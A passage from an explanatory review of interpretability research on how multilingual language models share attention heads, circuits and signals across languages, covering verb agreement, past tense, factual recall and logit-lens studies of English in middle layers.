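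Sharing looks less complete in larger models and across more languages. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) looked for retrieval heads, which copy relevant information from earlier in a prompt, in English, Chinese, German, Swahili and Afrikaans. All five languages shared 57.6% of the retrieval heads found in Qwen2.5-7B, 45.9% in Llama 3.1 8B and 41.5% in Phi-3.5 3B. In Phi, 20.3% of the heads were specific to English. A head counts as shared only if every language uses it, so these percentages would tend to fall as researchers add languages, even if each pair shared as much as before.

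### The same steps in separately trained models

Zhang and colleagues then repeated the indirect-object task in two monolingual models, GPT-2 small for English and a distilled version of CPM-Generate for Chinese. The models have the same architecture and size but were trained on completely different text. GPT-2 gave the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.5% of prompts, and CPM did so in 84.5%.

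GPT-2 and CPM both use duplicate-token, previous-token, induction, S-inhibition and name-mover heads, connected in much the same way. They differ in how they lower a name's score. GPT-2 has negative name movers, while CPM has a copy-suppression head that reads directly from the duplicate-token heads and lowers the score of the repeated name.

GPT-2 and CPM have no weights in common, so they must have learned this solution separately, perhaps because it is easy for a transformer to learn. A single model could also have learned it separately for each of two languages, using a different set of heads for each. Finding the same steps in English and Chinese is therefore not enough to call a circuit shared. The same heads must also carry out those steps in both languages, as they do in BLOOM.

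A head's position can show that two languages share it only within one model. GPT-2's main name movers are heads 6 and 9 in layer 9 and head 0 in layer 10, while CPM has name movers at head 9 in layer 8 and head 10 in layer 9. These numbers have no common meaning across separately trained models. Gidi and colleagues, who compare verb agreement in 29 languages, match heads only within a model. Monolingual models can provide a baseline for how similar two circuits become without any sharing.

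### A past tense that only English marks

In the second task, the English prompt "Now I walk. Yesterday I also" should continue with "walked". The Chinese prompt has the same structure, but the verb doesn't change. BLOOM was poor at the Chinese version, so Zhang and colleagues switched to Qwen2-0.5B-instruct, a small instruction-tuned model that is strong in both languages. Qwen's top prediction was the right verb form for 58% of the 62 verbs in English and 26% in Chinese.

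Both languages require the model to retrieve the verb from the first sentence, and English also requires it to change the form. The team looked for components that do each job and then disabled them:

| Disabled components | Effect in English | Effect in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Three copy heads in layer 21 | Past form drops 142 places in the ranking of possible next tokens, present form 221 | Right verb drops 202 places |
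| Two past-tense heads in layer 19 | Past form hardly moves, present form rises 83 places | Right verb rises 5 places |
| MLPs in the last four layers | Right form comes first for 18% of verbs, down from 58% | Right verb comes first for 24%, down from about 26% |

The copy heads are necessary in both languages. In English, the past-tense heads seem to suppress the present form, and the late MLPs are needed to produce the past form. Without those MLPs, words such as "visit" and "visits" ranked higher when the right answer was "visited", and accuracy in choosing the past form over the present form fell from about 97% to 47%, which is about chance. Qwen therefore appears to use one circuit to retrieve the verb in both languages, with an additional step in English to produce the ending.

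It is less clear that the past-tense heads are specific to English. They also promote Chinese verbs followed by 了, which often marks a completed action. The test scores only the bare verb. It shows that Qwen doesn't need these heads to produce that verb, but not whether Qwen uses them to decide if 了 should follow.

The method also treats the two languages differently. Path patching needs a pair of prompts with different correct answers, but the Chinese verb has only one form, so path patching could find heads that matter for tense in English but not heads that matter only in Chinese. The team also disabled heads by setting their output to zero, which Wang and colleagues avoided because later layers may rely on a head's average output. Some of the damage may come from removing that average, though this wouldn't easily explain why disabling the MLPs hurt English so much more than Chinese.

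### Flipping a Spanish verb with an English direction

A shared head is much stronger evidence if its signal also works in the other language. Ferrando and Costa-jussà tested this for the agreement head in Gemma 2B mentioned earlier. In their sentences, several words separate the subject from the verb, so the model has to carry the subject's number forward. For example, the verb should be "has" if the subject is "executive" and "have" if it is "executives".

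In both English and Spanish, information about whether the subject is singular or plural reaches the last position at layer 13, mainly through head 7. A neuron in the same layer's MLP then takes this information as input. When the subject is plural, the head's output gives the neuron a positive value, and the neuron promotes forms such as "are" and "were". When the subject is singular, the value is negative, and the neuron promotes forms such as "is" and "has". The neuron does the same for the Spanish verbs in the dataset.

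The team collected the head's outputs on English sentences and found the direction along which they varied most. This direction, $v_{\text{English}}$, cleanly separates singular subjects from plural ones. They then added it to the head's output $h$ on Spanish sentences, or subtracted it:

$$h' = h \pm \alpha\, v_{\text{English}}$$

The team chose $\alpha$, the strength of the change, using separate examples. Adding the direction made Gemma prefer a plural verb after a singular Spanish subject, and subtracting it did the reverse. In one example, the ten most likely next tokens included "era", "es" and "fue" (singular forms of "to be") before the change, and "son" and "eran" (plural forms) after it. Common words such as "de", "en" and "y" stayed on the list, so the direction changed the verb's number with little effect on the rest of the prediction.

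The circuits do differ, though. The MLP in layer 17 contributes more in Spanish than in English. One of its neurons responds only to plural subjects and promotes plural verbs in several languages other than English, such as the Italian "sembrano" and the French "ont". Head 7 sends this neuron the same number signal that the English circuit uses, so a signal can be shared even when some of the neurons that use it are specific to certain languages.

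Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B each have a similar head in a different position. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction reversed the Spanish prediction for plural subjects but only weakened the preference for the right verb for singular subjects. The paper acknowledges that the result covers only one family of models and two fairly closely related languages.

### Separating the component from the signal

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) returned to the indirect-object task with a method that records which components take part and what passes between them. The method traces a separate circuit for every prompt from a single run of the model and needs no altered prompt.

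The method starts from how an attention head determines where to look. Suppose a name mover at "to" is attending to "Mary". Let $x_d$ be the residual stream at "to" and $x_s$ the stream at "Mary". Before the head converts its scores into attention weights, the score for this pair is

$$A'_{ds} = x_d^\top\, \Omega\, x_s = \sum_k (x_d \cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot x_s)$$

The matrix $\Omega$ comes from the head's fixed weights. A standard decomposition splits it into channels, each with a direction $u_k$ for the attending position, a direction $v_k$ for the position it attends to, and a strength $\sigma_k$. A channel contributes to the attention score when the residual stream at each position has a large component along that position's direction.

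The stream $x_d$ is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, so the score also splits into one piece for each combination of component and channel. Each piece is a candidate signal. The method ranks the candidates by how much they contribute to the attention on "Mary", then removes them, largest first, until that attention falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are the signals that caused the head to attend to "Mary". The method then repeats the procedure on the heads that produced those signals, and so on back through the network.

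Franco and colleagues can then compare two circuits by their components or by their signals, where a signal is a connection together with the channel it uses. In both cases they calculate the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the fraction of items shared. In an invented example, head A influences head B through channel 3 in English and through channel 7 in Spanish. The circuits share both heads, so their distance by components is 0, but they share no signals, so their distance by signals is 1.

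The team traced 800 prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, using four sentence templates and both orders of the two names. In mGPT, a multilingual model, mostly the same heads and MLPs were active in all four languages. When the team grouped the circuits by their signals, they split mainly by whether the recipient came first ("Mary and John") or second ("John and Mary"), regardless of language. Within each group, the circuits divided further by language, though Spanish and Portuguese were more mixed than the others.

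In mGPT, changing the language altered the signals less than changing the order of two names did. Components carry language-specific signals, but their signals also vary within a language. In GPT-2 small, for example, one of the main name movers receives very different signals in English prompts depending on which name comes first. In Gemma 2 2B, however, language was the main division and name order had little effect, so the relative importance of language and name order depends on the model.

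Circuits also seem to differ more between languages that are less closely related. In mGPT, the average distance between two languages' circuits had a correlation of 0.83 with their difference in syntax and 0.88 with their distance in the family tree of languages. In Gemma 2 2B, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.84. But the four languages make only six pairs, and in Gemma the other four measures of linguistic distance showed no significant correlation. Franco and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

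These language-specific signals are compatible with the number signal that Ferrando and Costa-jussà found in both English and Spanish in the same model, Gemma 2 2B, because the two papers measured different things. The number signal is information that a head writes and that later neurons use to choose a verb form, while Franco and colleagues' signals determine which tokens a head attends to. A name mover could locate "Mary" through different channels in English and Spanish and still pass on the name in the same form. The channel comparison also records only whether a signal passed a threshold, so a small change in strength near that threshold looks the same as a change of channel. Inserting the English signals into a Spanish run would show whether the differences affect the answer.

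### Known facts and misdirected heads

If a model uses the same heads for two languages but the heads receive different signals in each, they might work well in one language and fail in the other. In *Bridging the Language Gap* (AAAI 2026), Sun, Huang and colleagues argue that this causes some factual errors. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the capital of the country where the American actress Anna Faris holds citizenship. It answered "Washington" in English but "Toronto" in Italian.

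The team traced the circuits with attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the results of many activation patches at once. They found some neurons that respond to the same thing in several languages, such as one for the United States, and others specific to one language. Seven of the ten most important heads were the same in English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. In the Anna Faris example, the same head connects to the America neurons in English but to the Canada neurons in Italian. When the researchers strengthened the America neurons and suppressed the Canada neurons during the Italian run, the model answered "Washington".

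This is good evidence that the Italian circuit can use the America neurons, but weaker evidence that the head causes the error, because the intervention bypasses the head. If an earlier layer had already linked Anna Faris to Canada, the head would have passed on that mistake even while working correctly, and strengthening the America neurons would still have fixed the answer.

A stronger test of the explanation is to retrain the heads. The team built a dataset of such questions in eight languages and selected 2,000 that the model answered correctly in English and wrongly in Japanese. They then fine-tuned only the 40 most important heads, under 2% of the model's weights. For comparison, they fine-tuned all the weights, used direct preference optimisation (DPO, a common form of preference tuning), and fine-tuned the 100 lowest-ranked heads. The table gives accuracy in percent on new questions:

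| Fine-tuning on Japanese examples | English | Japanese | Average of eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.02 | 9.99 | 15.34 |
| All weights | 12.30 | 22.35 | 15.17 |
| DPO | 15.50 | 24.10 | 15.98 |
| 100 lowest-ranked heads | 26.67 | 17.05 | 17.58 |
| 40 highest-ranked heads | 27.41 | 20.28 | 18.64 |

Tuning the top 40 heads raised accuracy in all eight languages, even though all the training examples were in Japanese. In tests with other training languages, accuracy sometimes rose more in another language than in the training language. Chinese examples raised Hebrew accuracy by 2.44 points, twice as much as Hebrew examples did. We would expect this if the languages share what the heads learn.

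Tuning the 100 lowest-ranked heads raised the average score by 2.24 points, about two-thirds of the 3.30-point gain from tuning the top 40. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on tuning the heads that the circuit analysis identified. The model may have learned to handle this type of question better, or to give the answer in the expected form. The extra gain of about one point from the top 40 heads fits Sun and colleagues' explanation, but it is much smaller than the main gain they report.

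They also report that tuning the top 40 heads lowered average performance on other benchmarks by only 0.85 points, compared with 24.58 for tuning all the weights. Part of that difference probably arose because the full tuning run went badly. The model it produced scored 6.1% on the English version of MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test on which guessing would score about 25%. It had probably stopped answering in the required format, so the score is a poor measure of how much knowledge it lost.

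Even after the best fine-tuning, the model answered fewer than one in five questions correctly on average. Many of the remaining errors may be unrelated to misdirected heads, since the model also got most of the questions wrong in English. The selection of training examples also matters, because a model that answers a question correctly in English must already have the fact in some form. The separate representations reported in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* may be a better explanation for facts that a model learned in only one language. Sun and colleagues also studied only instruction-tuned models, so the faulty connections could have come from pretraining or from instruction tuning.

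## Verb agreement in 29 languages before and after instruction tuning

Gidi and colleagues tested whether instruction tuning changes what languages share by studying verb agreement in models before and after tuning. Ferrando and Costa-jussà had studied verb agreement only in English and Spanish, and in one family of models. Gidi and colleagues covered 29 languages and six base models: BLOOM 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B. They then compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions.

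The languages differ in how much a verb changes with its subject. Spanish has six present-tense forms of "hablar" ("to speak"), from "hablo" to "hablan". English only adds an "s" after "he" or "she", and Swedish uses "talar" for every subject. The paper calls a language conjugating if its verbs change with the subject. Of the 29 languages, 24 are conjugating, four are not (Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish), and English is in between. If a model has a shared circuit for agreement, it should use the same heads for Spanish and Finnish, and rely on them less for Swedish.

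### From a conjugation table to a map of heads

Every prompt is a translation of the same template. In Spanish, one prompt is *Conjugación del verbo comer en presente: Tú*, which should continue with "comes" ("you eat"). Replacing "Tú" with "Yo" ("I") changes the right answer to "como". The team chose this phrasing because it gave the correct form the highest probability in preliminary tests. It also keeps the two prompts aligned, which patching requires. But the phrasing resembles a line from a grammar book, and Spanish speakers usually leave the pronoun out. The paper acknowledges that some of the heads the team found may not matter in ordinary sentences.

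Two filters then remove many of the verbs. The token filter keeps a verb only if its two forms are identical up to the last token. "Como" and "comes" pass because each is a single token. "Meto" and "metes" ("I put", "you put") pass because they split into "met" plus "o" or "es", so the prompt includes "met" and the model only has to predict the ending. "Conozco" and "conoces" ("I know", "you know") fail because they differ before the last token. The filter therefore tends to exclude verbs whose stem changes, which may be the ones a model handles differently in each language.

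The accuracy filter removes prompts that the model gets wrong, so the results describe how a model conjugates verbs when it succeeds. A language stays in the analysis of a model only if at least 50 prompts pass both filters, and the patching used 50 of them.

For each pair of prompts, the team patched one attention head at a time from the clean run into the corrupted run, then averaged each head's effect over the 50 prompts. This gives a map with one number per head, or 1,024 numbers for Llama 2 7B.

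### Two ways to score a head

The team scored each patch in two ways. Target-logit recovery is the increase in the score of the right answer:

$$M_{\text{target}}(\ell,h)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(L^{(i)}_{\text{patch}}[y_{\text{clean}}]-L^{(i)}_{\text{corr}}[y_{\text{clean}}]\right)$$

Here $\ell$ and $h$ identify the layer and the head, $n$ is the number of prompts, and $L[y_{\text{clean}}]$ is the logit of the form that fits the clean prompt. Minimal-pair recovery is a version of the recovery fraction used in most patching experiments. It compares the two competing forms:

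$$M_{\text{pair}}(\ell,h)=\frac{\Delta_{\text{patch}}-\Delta_{\text{corr}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}}-\Delta_{\text{corr}}+\epsilon},\qquad \Delta = L[y_{\text{clean}}]-L[y_{\text{corr}}]$$

Each $\Delta$ is an average over the prompts, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Some invented scores for "comer" show how the two measures can disagree:

| Run | "comes" | "como" | Difference | Target-logit recovery | Minimal-pair recovery |
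|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: "Tú" | 14.0 | 9.0 | +5.0 | | |
| Corrupted: "Yo" | 10.0 | 13.0 | −3.0 | | |
| "Yo", with head A from the clean run | 11.5 | 12.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| "Yo", with head B from the clean run | 11.5 | 14.5 | −3.0 | 1.5 | 0 |

Head A shifts the model's preference from "como" towards "comes". Head B contributes nothing to agreement because it raises the logits of both forms equally, perhaps by promoting any form of "comer". Target-logit recovery gives the two heads the same score, and only minimal-pair recovery distinguishes them.

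However, minimal-pair recovery needs two different answers, so it doesn't work for Swedish, where the answer is "talar" after both "jag" ("I") and "du" ("you"). Target-logit recovery still works there, because changing the pronoun may slightly raise or lower the score of "talar". Gidi and colleagues therefore use minimal-pair recovery to compare the conjugating languages with each other, and target-logit recovery for comparisons that include the others.

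To compare two languages, they take the absolute value of every number in each map and calculate the Pearson correlation between the maps. A high correlation means the heads with large effects in one language also have large effects in the other. Because the absolute values remove the sign, the correlation measures only shared location, and a head that promotes the right form in Spanish but suppresses it in Polish counts as shared.

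### Similarity among the conjugating languages

Under minimal-pair recovery, the average correlation between two conjugating languages was 0.59. It was positive for all four contrasts and in both directions of patching:

| Contrast | Spanish example | Mean correlation in the two directions |
|---|---|---|
| "I" and singular "you" | hablo, hablas | 0.69 and 0.63 |
| "I" and "he" | hablo, habla | 0.60 and 0.64 |
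| "he" and "they" | habla, hablan | 0.54 and 0.56 |
| "we" and "they" | hablamos, hablan | 0.52 and 0.50 |

The similarity extended beyond closely related languages. The average correlation of 0.59 means that the importance of attention heads in one language accounts for only about 35% of the variation in their importance in another. The standard deviation was 0.32, so some pairs of languages must share much less than the average. Gemma, Mistral and Qwen showed the most consistent similarity, while BLOOM and the Llama models had more mixed results and more missing comparisons.

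The average covers 11,622 comparisons, but they are far from independent. Twenty-four languages make only 276 pairs, and the same pairs recur across eight conditions and six models. A language with an unusual map lowers the value of every comparison that includes it.

Some of the 0.59 may also come from heads that are important for any prompt of this form. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Gidi and colleagues did not run an unrelated task as a control. Their best substitute is the comparison with languages that don't conjugate verbs, where the template is the same but the verb doesn't have to agree with the subject.

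Under target-logit recovery, the conjugating languages resembled each other more than they resembled Chinese or the Scandinavian languages, and this held in every model family. This suggests that the correlations did not come only from heads that process the template, since Swedish would then have resembled Spanish about as much as Italian did. The languages without conjugation did not closely resemble each other either.

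However, changing the subject has a smaller effect in Swedish, because the correct verb form stays the same. Smaller effects produce noisier maps, which lowers correlations even if the underlying circuits are alike. Measurement noise may therefore explain some of the gap between the two groups.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* provides some independent support. Among the 57 languages it studied, those with more similar syntax shared more of the units that respond to verb agreement. In English, subject-verb agreement also used many of the same units as other kinds of agreement, such as that between "these" and "books". The heads that Gidi and colleagues found may therefore serve agreement in general.

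Among conjugating languages, similarity was higher and varied less under minimal-pair recovery than under target-logit recovery. The paper concludes that languages share the choice of ending more than they share the broader prediction of the right word. This makes sense if heads like B, which promote the verb itself, differ more between languages than heads like A.

### English with and without an ending

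English allows a comparison within one language because the verb changes between "I speak" and "he speaks" but not between "I speak" and "you speak". In all six models, the English map was more similar to the maps of the conjugating languages when the contrast involved the third person singular. The increase in similarity was largest in Gemma 2 9B and BLOOM 7B, and small in Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B.

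This is better evidence than the comparison with Swedish, because the language and the amount of training text stay the same. It suggests that a model uses the shared heads when it has to choose an ending, and that English does not differ from the other languages in every case. But noise is still a problem, because English also has two different answers only when the verb changes.

### What the shared heads attend to

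Two languages could use the same head for different purposes. To check this, the team took the 20 most important heads in each language and measured how much of their attention went to the pronoun, to the infinitive and to the rest of the prompt. They measured it at the last position, where the model predicts the ending:

| Heads | Pronoun | Infinitive | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugating languages, minimal-pair recovery | 0.288 | 0.023 | 0.689 |
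| Conjugating languages, target-logit recovery | 0.291 | 0.024 | 0.685 |
| Other languages, target-logit recovery | 0.177 | 0.061 | 0.762 |

(Each value for the infinitive is 1 minus the other two.) Heads in conjugating languages attend more to the pronoun, as expected if they transfer information about the subject, but most of their attention goes elsewhere in the prompt.

Gidi and colleagues then took each head that ranked in the top 20 for two languages and compared its three attention values between them. The average similarity was about 0.93, which they describe as exceptionally high. But with only three values, one of which is usually much larger than the others, almost any two heads will look similar. The last two rows of the table have a cosine similarity of 0.98 and a correlation of 0.97, even though they show what the paper calls a stark difference between conjugating and other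 languages. These rows are averages, which vary less than single heads do, so they aren't a fair baseline for the 0.93, but they show that a high value means little here. Comparing different heads in the same language would be more informative.

The attention results fit the idea that shared heads have similar functions, but they don't prove it. The English direction that flipped Spanish verbs in Gemma 2B is stronger evidence for a shared signal, though for far fewer languages.

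### When the similarity appears

The team also tested eight checkpoints of BLOOM 1.7B, from step 1,000 to step 300,000 of pretraining. Similarity between languages tended to rise over training under both measures. It rose sharply and then levelled off for some pairs of languages, and rose more slowly for others. Minimal-pair recovery gave a more irregular curve than target-logit recovery.

This suggests that pretraining gradually makes the agreement heads of different languages more similar, much as the concept swaps in EuroLLM became more accurate over its pretraining. A model that is still learning to conjugate may also produce noisier maps, which would make the early similarity look too low. But performance alone does not explain the differences. Among finished base models, Gidi and colleagues found that similarity did not rise consistently with model size, and that languages with similar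 accuracy could differ considerably in how much they shared.

### Five models before and after instruction tuning

For the comparison with instruction-tuned models, the team used a smaller set of 16 languages and five pairs of models:

| Base model | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|
| BLOOM 1.7B | BLOOMZ 1.7B |
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 2B IT |
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 |
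| Qwen2 1.5B | Qwen2 1.5B Instruct |

Instruction tuning changed the similarity between languages modestly, raising it in some models and lowering it in others. Gidi and colleagues conclude that the shared structure is already present in the base models and that instruction tuning does not substantially reorganise it.

The result counts against the idea that tuning mainly on English makes each language rely more on its own heads for agreement. If it did, we would expect similarity to fall, at least in the models with the most English tuning data. But the comparison was not designed to isolate the effect of English, and the developers of the five models used very different data.

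Gemma 2 is the clearest case of tuning in English. According to *Gemma 2* (2024), its developers fine-tuned it on English-only prompts and answers. They then trained it further with a reward model, which scores answers and was itself trained on English-only human preferences.

Llama 2 Chat is similar but less well documented. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes 27,540 written examples and more than 1.4 million comparisons between answers, and states that the first version concentrated predominantly on English. However, the base model had already seen mostly English, which made up 89.7% of the pretraining data according to the developers' figures, reproduced in *MEXA* (2024). English tuning continues that imbalance, so a stable result in Llama 2 is weak evidence of how the same tuning would affect a model with a more even mix of languages.

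BLOOM has the more even mix, but its tuning data was multilingual too. Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues built the dataset, xP3, to match the languages of BLOOM's pretraining (*Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, 2022). It combines 83 datasets in 46 languages (*BLOOM*, 2022). English made up 39% of xP3, compared with 30% of the pretraining data. The 39% understates the prominence of English, because the instructions were in English even when the material was in another language. BLOOMZ 1.7B trained on 8.39 billion tokens of this data, a little over 2% of the number used in its pretraining.

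It is hard to establish even which languages Mistral and Qwen models were pretrained on. *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners* (2024) reports an unsuccessful search for this information.

Measuring agreement heads in three tuned versions of BLOOM 7.1B would show more about the effect of English than comparing five unrelated models does. Besides BLOOMZ, Muennighoff and colleagues had already released BLOOMZ-P3, tuned only on English data, and a version tuned on xP3 with many of the instructions translated into the language of the material. All three started from the same base model and trained for the same number of steps. BLOOMZ-P3 and BLOOMZ differ in more than language, because xP3 added new tasks such as translation. BLOOMZ and the version with translated instructions are a closer match, since they differ mainly in the language of the instructions.

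### What the comparison could miss

Sixteen languages make 120 pairs, and only 15 of them include English. If tuning moved English away from the other languages and left the others unchanged, an average over all pairs would change very little. Reporting the English pairs separately would make the comparison more sensitive to such a shift.

The accuracy filter can also hide damage. If tuning made a model fail on half of its Finnish verbs, the filter would remove those verbs and the map would describe only the half that still worked. The base and tuned models may also pass the filter on different verbs, so their maps would be based on partly different prompts.

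Gidi and colleagues note that they measure how information about the subject moves between positions, not what the MLPs do with it. Tuning could, for example, change the neurons that read the number signal in Gemma 2B without changing which heads matter, and their measurement would not detect that change.

The correlation also doesn't measure how strong the effects are. If tuning doubled the effect of every head in Spanish, the correlation between Spanish and Italian would stay the same. Fine-tuning can change this strength. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small on a task in which the model must give a later year than the one in the prompt. Most of the circuit's components stayed similar, and a head examined in detail kept much the same attention pattern, but the fine-tuned model did better because the existing heads had a stronger effect.

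Conjugation tables are probably a small part of what instruction tuning teaches. Tuning may leave a model's ability to conjugate verbs unchanged while altering circuits that matter more for answering requests, such as those that determine the language of the answer.

### Stable similarity with different heads

Even a perfectly stable correlation between languages would not show that each language kept its own heads. An invented model with four heads makes this clear. The numbers are the absolute minimal-pair recovery of each head, before and after tuning:

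| Language | Before: heads 1, 2, 3, 4 | After: heads 1, 2, 3, 4 | Correlation between before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0.6, 0.2 | −0.67 |
| Italian | 0.4, 0.4, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0.4, 0.4 | −1.00 |
| Finnish | 0.2, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6 | −0.67 |

Before tuning, the correlation is 0.82 between Spanish and Italian, 0.82 between Italian and Finnish, and 0.33 between Spanish and Finnish, for an average of 0.66. After tuning, every language has moved from heads 1 and 2 to heads 3 and 4, and the heads that mattered before no longer do. Because all the languages moved in the same way, the three correlations are unchanged, and a comparison between languages would show no change.

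The last column does show the move, because it compares each language with itself. Gidi and colleagues do not report this comparison. They say they never compare head positions across architectures or checkpoints, which is sensible for separately trained models. But a tuned model starts from its base model's weights, so each head has an obvious counterpart. The team could have correlated Gemma 2 2B's Spanish map with its tuned version's using data they already had, provided they allowed for noise in both maps.

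A complete move like the one in the example is unlikely, because studies that compare the same components before and after tuning usually find considerable continuity. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) identified the heads that Llama 7B uses to keep track of which object is where, tested them in three fine-tuned versions, and concluded that fine-tuning strengthened a mechanism the model already had. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that the heads representing which task a prompt calls for largely overlap between base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, though for most tasks the tuned versions had more of these heads.

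Continuity is less complete for connections. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studied how a number in the prompt pulls a model's estimate towards it. Base and tuned models shared 64% to 66% of their top 5% of connections. Two random selections of that size would share about 5%, so much of the circuit remained after tuning. But two versions of the task within a single model shared only slightly more, 66% to 71%, so part of the difference between base and tuned models may come from instability in the ranking of connections.

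These results make it plausible that models mostly keep their agreement heads for Spanish and Finnish through instruction tuning. But none of the three studies compares languages, so they don't show whether tuning in English preserves the Finnish heads as well as it preserves the English ones.

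## English words in the middle layers before and after instruction tuning

English-centred tuning could have changed the attention heads for verb agreement, and it could also have changed which language a model's middle layers resemble. If a French prompt produced English-looking activations halfway through the network, and tuning made them look more English still, that would suggest that tuning had shifted the model towards English. Researchers have mostly looked for this with the logit lens, but they disagree about what the lens detects.

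### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

The logit lens can apply the final word-prediction step to a middle layer because the residual stream has the same width throughout. If $h^{(j)}$ is the stream at the last position after layer $j$ and $u_t$ is again the output vector for token $t$, the lens gives, apart from normalisation,

$$P_j(t)=\frac{e^{\,u_t\cdot h^{(j)}}}{\sum_{s} e^{\,u_s\cdot h^{(j)}}}$$

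This is the model's actual prediction at the last layer, and at an earlier layer it is what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the lens to three sizes of Llama 2. A typical prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations and ends with *Français: "fleur" - 中文: "*, which should continue with 花 ("flower"). They chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations, so that they could read the probabilities of 花 and "flower" directly at every layer. They also tested the models on repeating a Chinese word and filling in a word missing from a sentence.

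In the translation and fill-in tasks, neither "flower" nor 花 had any noticeable probability in the first half of the network. The lens spread its probability almost evenly over the 32,000 tokens, with an entropy of about 14 bits out of a possible 15. The probability of "flower" rose sharply around the middle layer, then declined while that of 花 slowly increased. The probability of 花 then rose sharply in the last five layers. This happened in all three sizes of Llama 2, whose mostly English pretraining data was 0.13% Chinese.

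English also came first in most languages when the model only had to repeat a word. The exception was Chinese, where the Chinese word rose together with the English one. Wendler and colleagues suspect tokenisation is responsible. All of their Chinese words are single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. A word without its own token is harder to detect with the lens, which favours English.

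### An English word without English processing

This result could mean that the model translates "fleur" into English, works on the English word and translates the answer into Chinese. It could also mean that the middle layers work with concepts, and that the concept of a flower lies closer to the English word than to the Chinese one. Wendler and colleagues prefer the second explanation because most of the activation in those layers points in directions that the lens barely registers.

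They measured this with a quantity they call token energy, which compares the activation's average squared cosine with the output vectors to the same average among the output vectors themselves:

$$E(h)^2=\frac{\frac{1}{v}\sum_t \cos^2(h,u_t)}{\frac{1}{v^2}\sum_{s,t}\cos^2(u_s,u_t)}$$

Here $v$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. In the 70-billion-parameter model, which has 80 layers, $E$ stayed at around 20% up to layer 70, then rose to about 30% as the top word changed from English to Chinese. English words ranked highest from layer 41 to layer 70, while the activation was still far from resembling any word.

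An invented example in three dimensions, adapted from the paper's own sketch, shows how an English word can win without any English in the activation. The first dimension stands for the concept of a flower, the second for language (negative for English, positive for Chinese), and the third for anything else the model needs to keep track of. The output vector for "flower" is (0.9, −0.4, 0) and the one for 花 is (0.6, 0.8, 0):

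| Activation | Concept | Language | Other | Score for "flower" | Score for 花 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | 5 | 0 | 8 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Last layer | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 7.0 |

If these were the only two words, the lens would give "flower" a probability of 82% at the middle layer, although the activation there is neutral between the languages. "Flower" scores higher because its output vector has a larger component along the concept direction, perhaps because the model saw that word far more often in training. The largest number in the activation, the 8, affects neither score. It could encode the instruction to answer in Chinese, which later layers can use even though the lens can't detect it.

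The lens can only identify directions that resemble output words, and no token represents the concept of a flower independently of language. We would therefore expect English readouts from a model with a shared concept space biased towards English. But a model that translated everything into English would also produce them, so the lens can't distinguish between the two. The concept-patching experiments, in which averaging over several languages improved the patch, are better evidence for shared concepts.

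### Nouns in English, articles in French

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, take a view closer to the first reading. They argue that models make their key decisions in a space closest to English, whatever the input or output language. Single-word tasks may not be typical of what models do, so they had four larger models generate 720 sentences each and checked, for every word, whether its English equivalent appeared in the lens output.

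In one example, Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat. The lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but it showed no English equivalent for "du" or "le". In both Llama and Aya-23 35B, nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, while prepositions, articles and conjunctions rarely did.

When the models wrote Mandarin, the share of words that appeared in English first was 71% in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama and 41% in Aya. Gemma is the least multilingual of the four by the paper's count and Aya the most, which fits the idea that models with more multilingual pretraining go through English less often. That idea doesn't explain the gap between Mixtral and Llama, which also appeared in French (63% and 57%) and German (71% and 58%), languages that both models cover well. Aya had the lowest rate even though it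 is half the size of Llama, which doesn't fit Schut and colleagues' suggestion that smaller models may depend more on English.

Tokenisation doesn't explain the gap between Gemma and Aya. In the test vocabulary, 50 of 64 Mandarin words are single tokens for Gemma and 47 for Aya, so the lens had about the same chance of finding the Mandarin word in both.

The simplest version of the translation theory, in which the model composes an English sentence and then translates it, doesn't easily explain the difference between word classes. Such a model should produce "the" as well as "lake". Schut and colleagues conclude that the model handles grammatical words in the language it is writing. That is plausible, because the choice between "le" and "la" depends on the gender of the French noun, and English nouns have no grammatical gender. However, a search for matching English words may also miss some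 grammatical words, such as "du", which has no single English equivalent. The lens also can't distinguish between languages when a word is spelled the same in both, such as "water" in Dutch and English.

### Steering French text with an English vector

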